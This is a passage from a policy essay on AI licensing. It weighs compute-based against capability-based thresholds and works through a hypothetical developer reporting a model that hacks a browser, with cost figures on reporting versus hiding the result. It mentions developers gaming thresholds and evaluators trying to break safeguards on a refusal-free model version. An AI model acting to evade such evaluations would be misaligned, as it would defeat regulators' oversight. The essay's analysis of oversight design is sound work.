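
Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly. Several laws base theirs on the computing power used to train a model, because it is easy to measure and developers know it in advance. De Mooy points out that a developer can arrange its training to stay below the threshold, and that better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computing power. Additional training that takes little computing power can also make a finished model much more capable without crossing the threshold. De Mooy would therefore use computing power only to decide which models to examine.

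Capability thresholds have their own problems. Testers can't apply one until they can measure the capability reliably. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, raised this objection to the mandatory safety thresholds that Amodei proposed in an essay published on 30 November (Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*). Once a threshold is published, developers also know which score to avoid and may train or test their models accordingly. And some dangers won't be on any list, so a licensor that could act only on listed dangers couldn't keep a new one off the market.

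Discretion does less damage to reporting when the licensor uses it to write future rules. The licensor could revise the thresholds every six months and apply the new ones only to models whose developers hadn't yet registered their tests. American agencies normally have to consult the public and explain their reasons before they change a binding rule. Khan values this requirement because an agency that can revise its standards at will is open to influence from the companies that understand those standards best.

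The licensor could keep a reserve power, with the same limits as the emergency exception, for dangers that the published rules don't list. Developers would still face some uncertainty, but only about those dangers. This seems acceptable if it lets the licensor stop something nobody foresaw.

### Two weeks before release

Suppose a country adopts most of these rules. A reporting office receives test results, and a separate licensor can restrict models according to a published scale from level 1 to level 4. The office assigns each developer an outside evaluator and pays the evaluator from an industry levy.

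A developer plans to release a model on 15 June. In April it registered its main tests, including a long hacking test on a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. On 1 June the model breaks into a widely used browser without human help. This puts the model at level 3, so the developer can release it only with customer identity checks, monitoring, and safeguards that the evaluator has tried and failed to break.

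1. **By 4 June**, the developer sends the office the result, the logs and a description of its methods. Because it reported within 72 hours, it can't be fined for failing to notice the capability earlier.
2. **On 5 June**, the office confirms that the report is complete and sends the licensor the evidence it needs to check the level. Nobody can use the report to cancel the developer's government contracts or restrict its older models.
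3. **By 15 June**, the evaluator repeats the test and tries to get round the safeguards.
4. **By 19 June**, the licensor chooses an outcome from the fixed list and gives written reasons. If it misses the deadline, the developer can release the model once it has met the level 3 conditions. If the developer thinks the model belongs at level 2, it can appeal.

If the evaluator discovered that criminals had already stolen the model, a minister could use the emergency power straight away. The order would lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it.

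Say the evaluator breaks the safeguards once, the developer repairs them, and the model comes out on 13 July, four weeks late. At $5 million a day, the delay costs $140 million. The safeguards cost another $60 million, so the developer loses $200 million by reporting.

To hide the result, the developer would have to falsify a registered test. The evaluator repeats a random quarter of all registered tests and would find the capability if it repeated this one. Thirty employees know the truth, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. After release, outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering the capability. Together, these give the developer about a 56% chance of being caught.

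A developer caught hiding the result would be fined five times what it saved, or $1 billion, and would still have to pay for the safeguards. Its expected loss from hiding the result is about $590 million, nearly three times the cost of reporting it. Even if the evaluator and the employees never caught anyone, the outsiders alone would bring the expected loss to $212 million. If the fine were instead California's maximum of $1 million, that loss would fall to about $34 million, and hiding the result would cost less than reporting it.

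In April, the developer might have considered a weak test. If a proper test costs $20 million and the model has a 30% chance of being at level 3, the developer expects to lose $80 million by testing properly, including the likely cost of a bad result. A test that costs half as much and misses the capability half the time reduces the expected loss to $40 million.

If the developer were fined only when the evaluator later found a capability the developer had missed, the fine would have to be about $870 million to make the weak test unattractive. A much smaller fine works if it penalises low effort directly, because the developer then risks a penalty whether or not its model turns out to be dangerous. If the evaluator reads the logs of every registered test and spots half of the weak ones, any fine above $80 million is enough.

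The release ban at level 4 is harder to enforce. If the release was worth $3 billion, a fine of five times that would be $15 billion, more than many companies could pay. A developer that expects to go bankrupt without the release might hide the result anyway. Its executives might be less willing to hide it if they had to sign the test results under penalty of perjury. For models that might reach level 4, the evaluator should also repeat every registered test.
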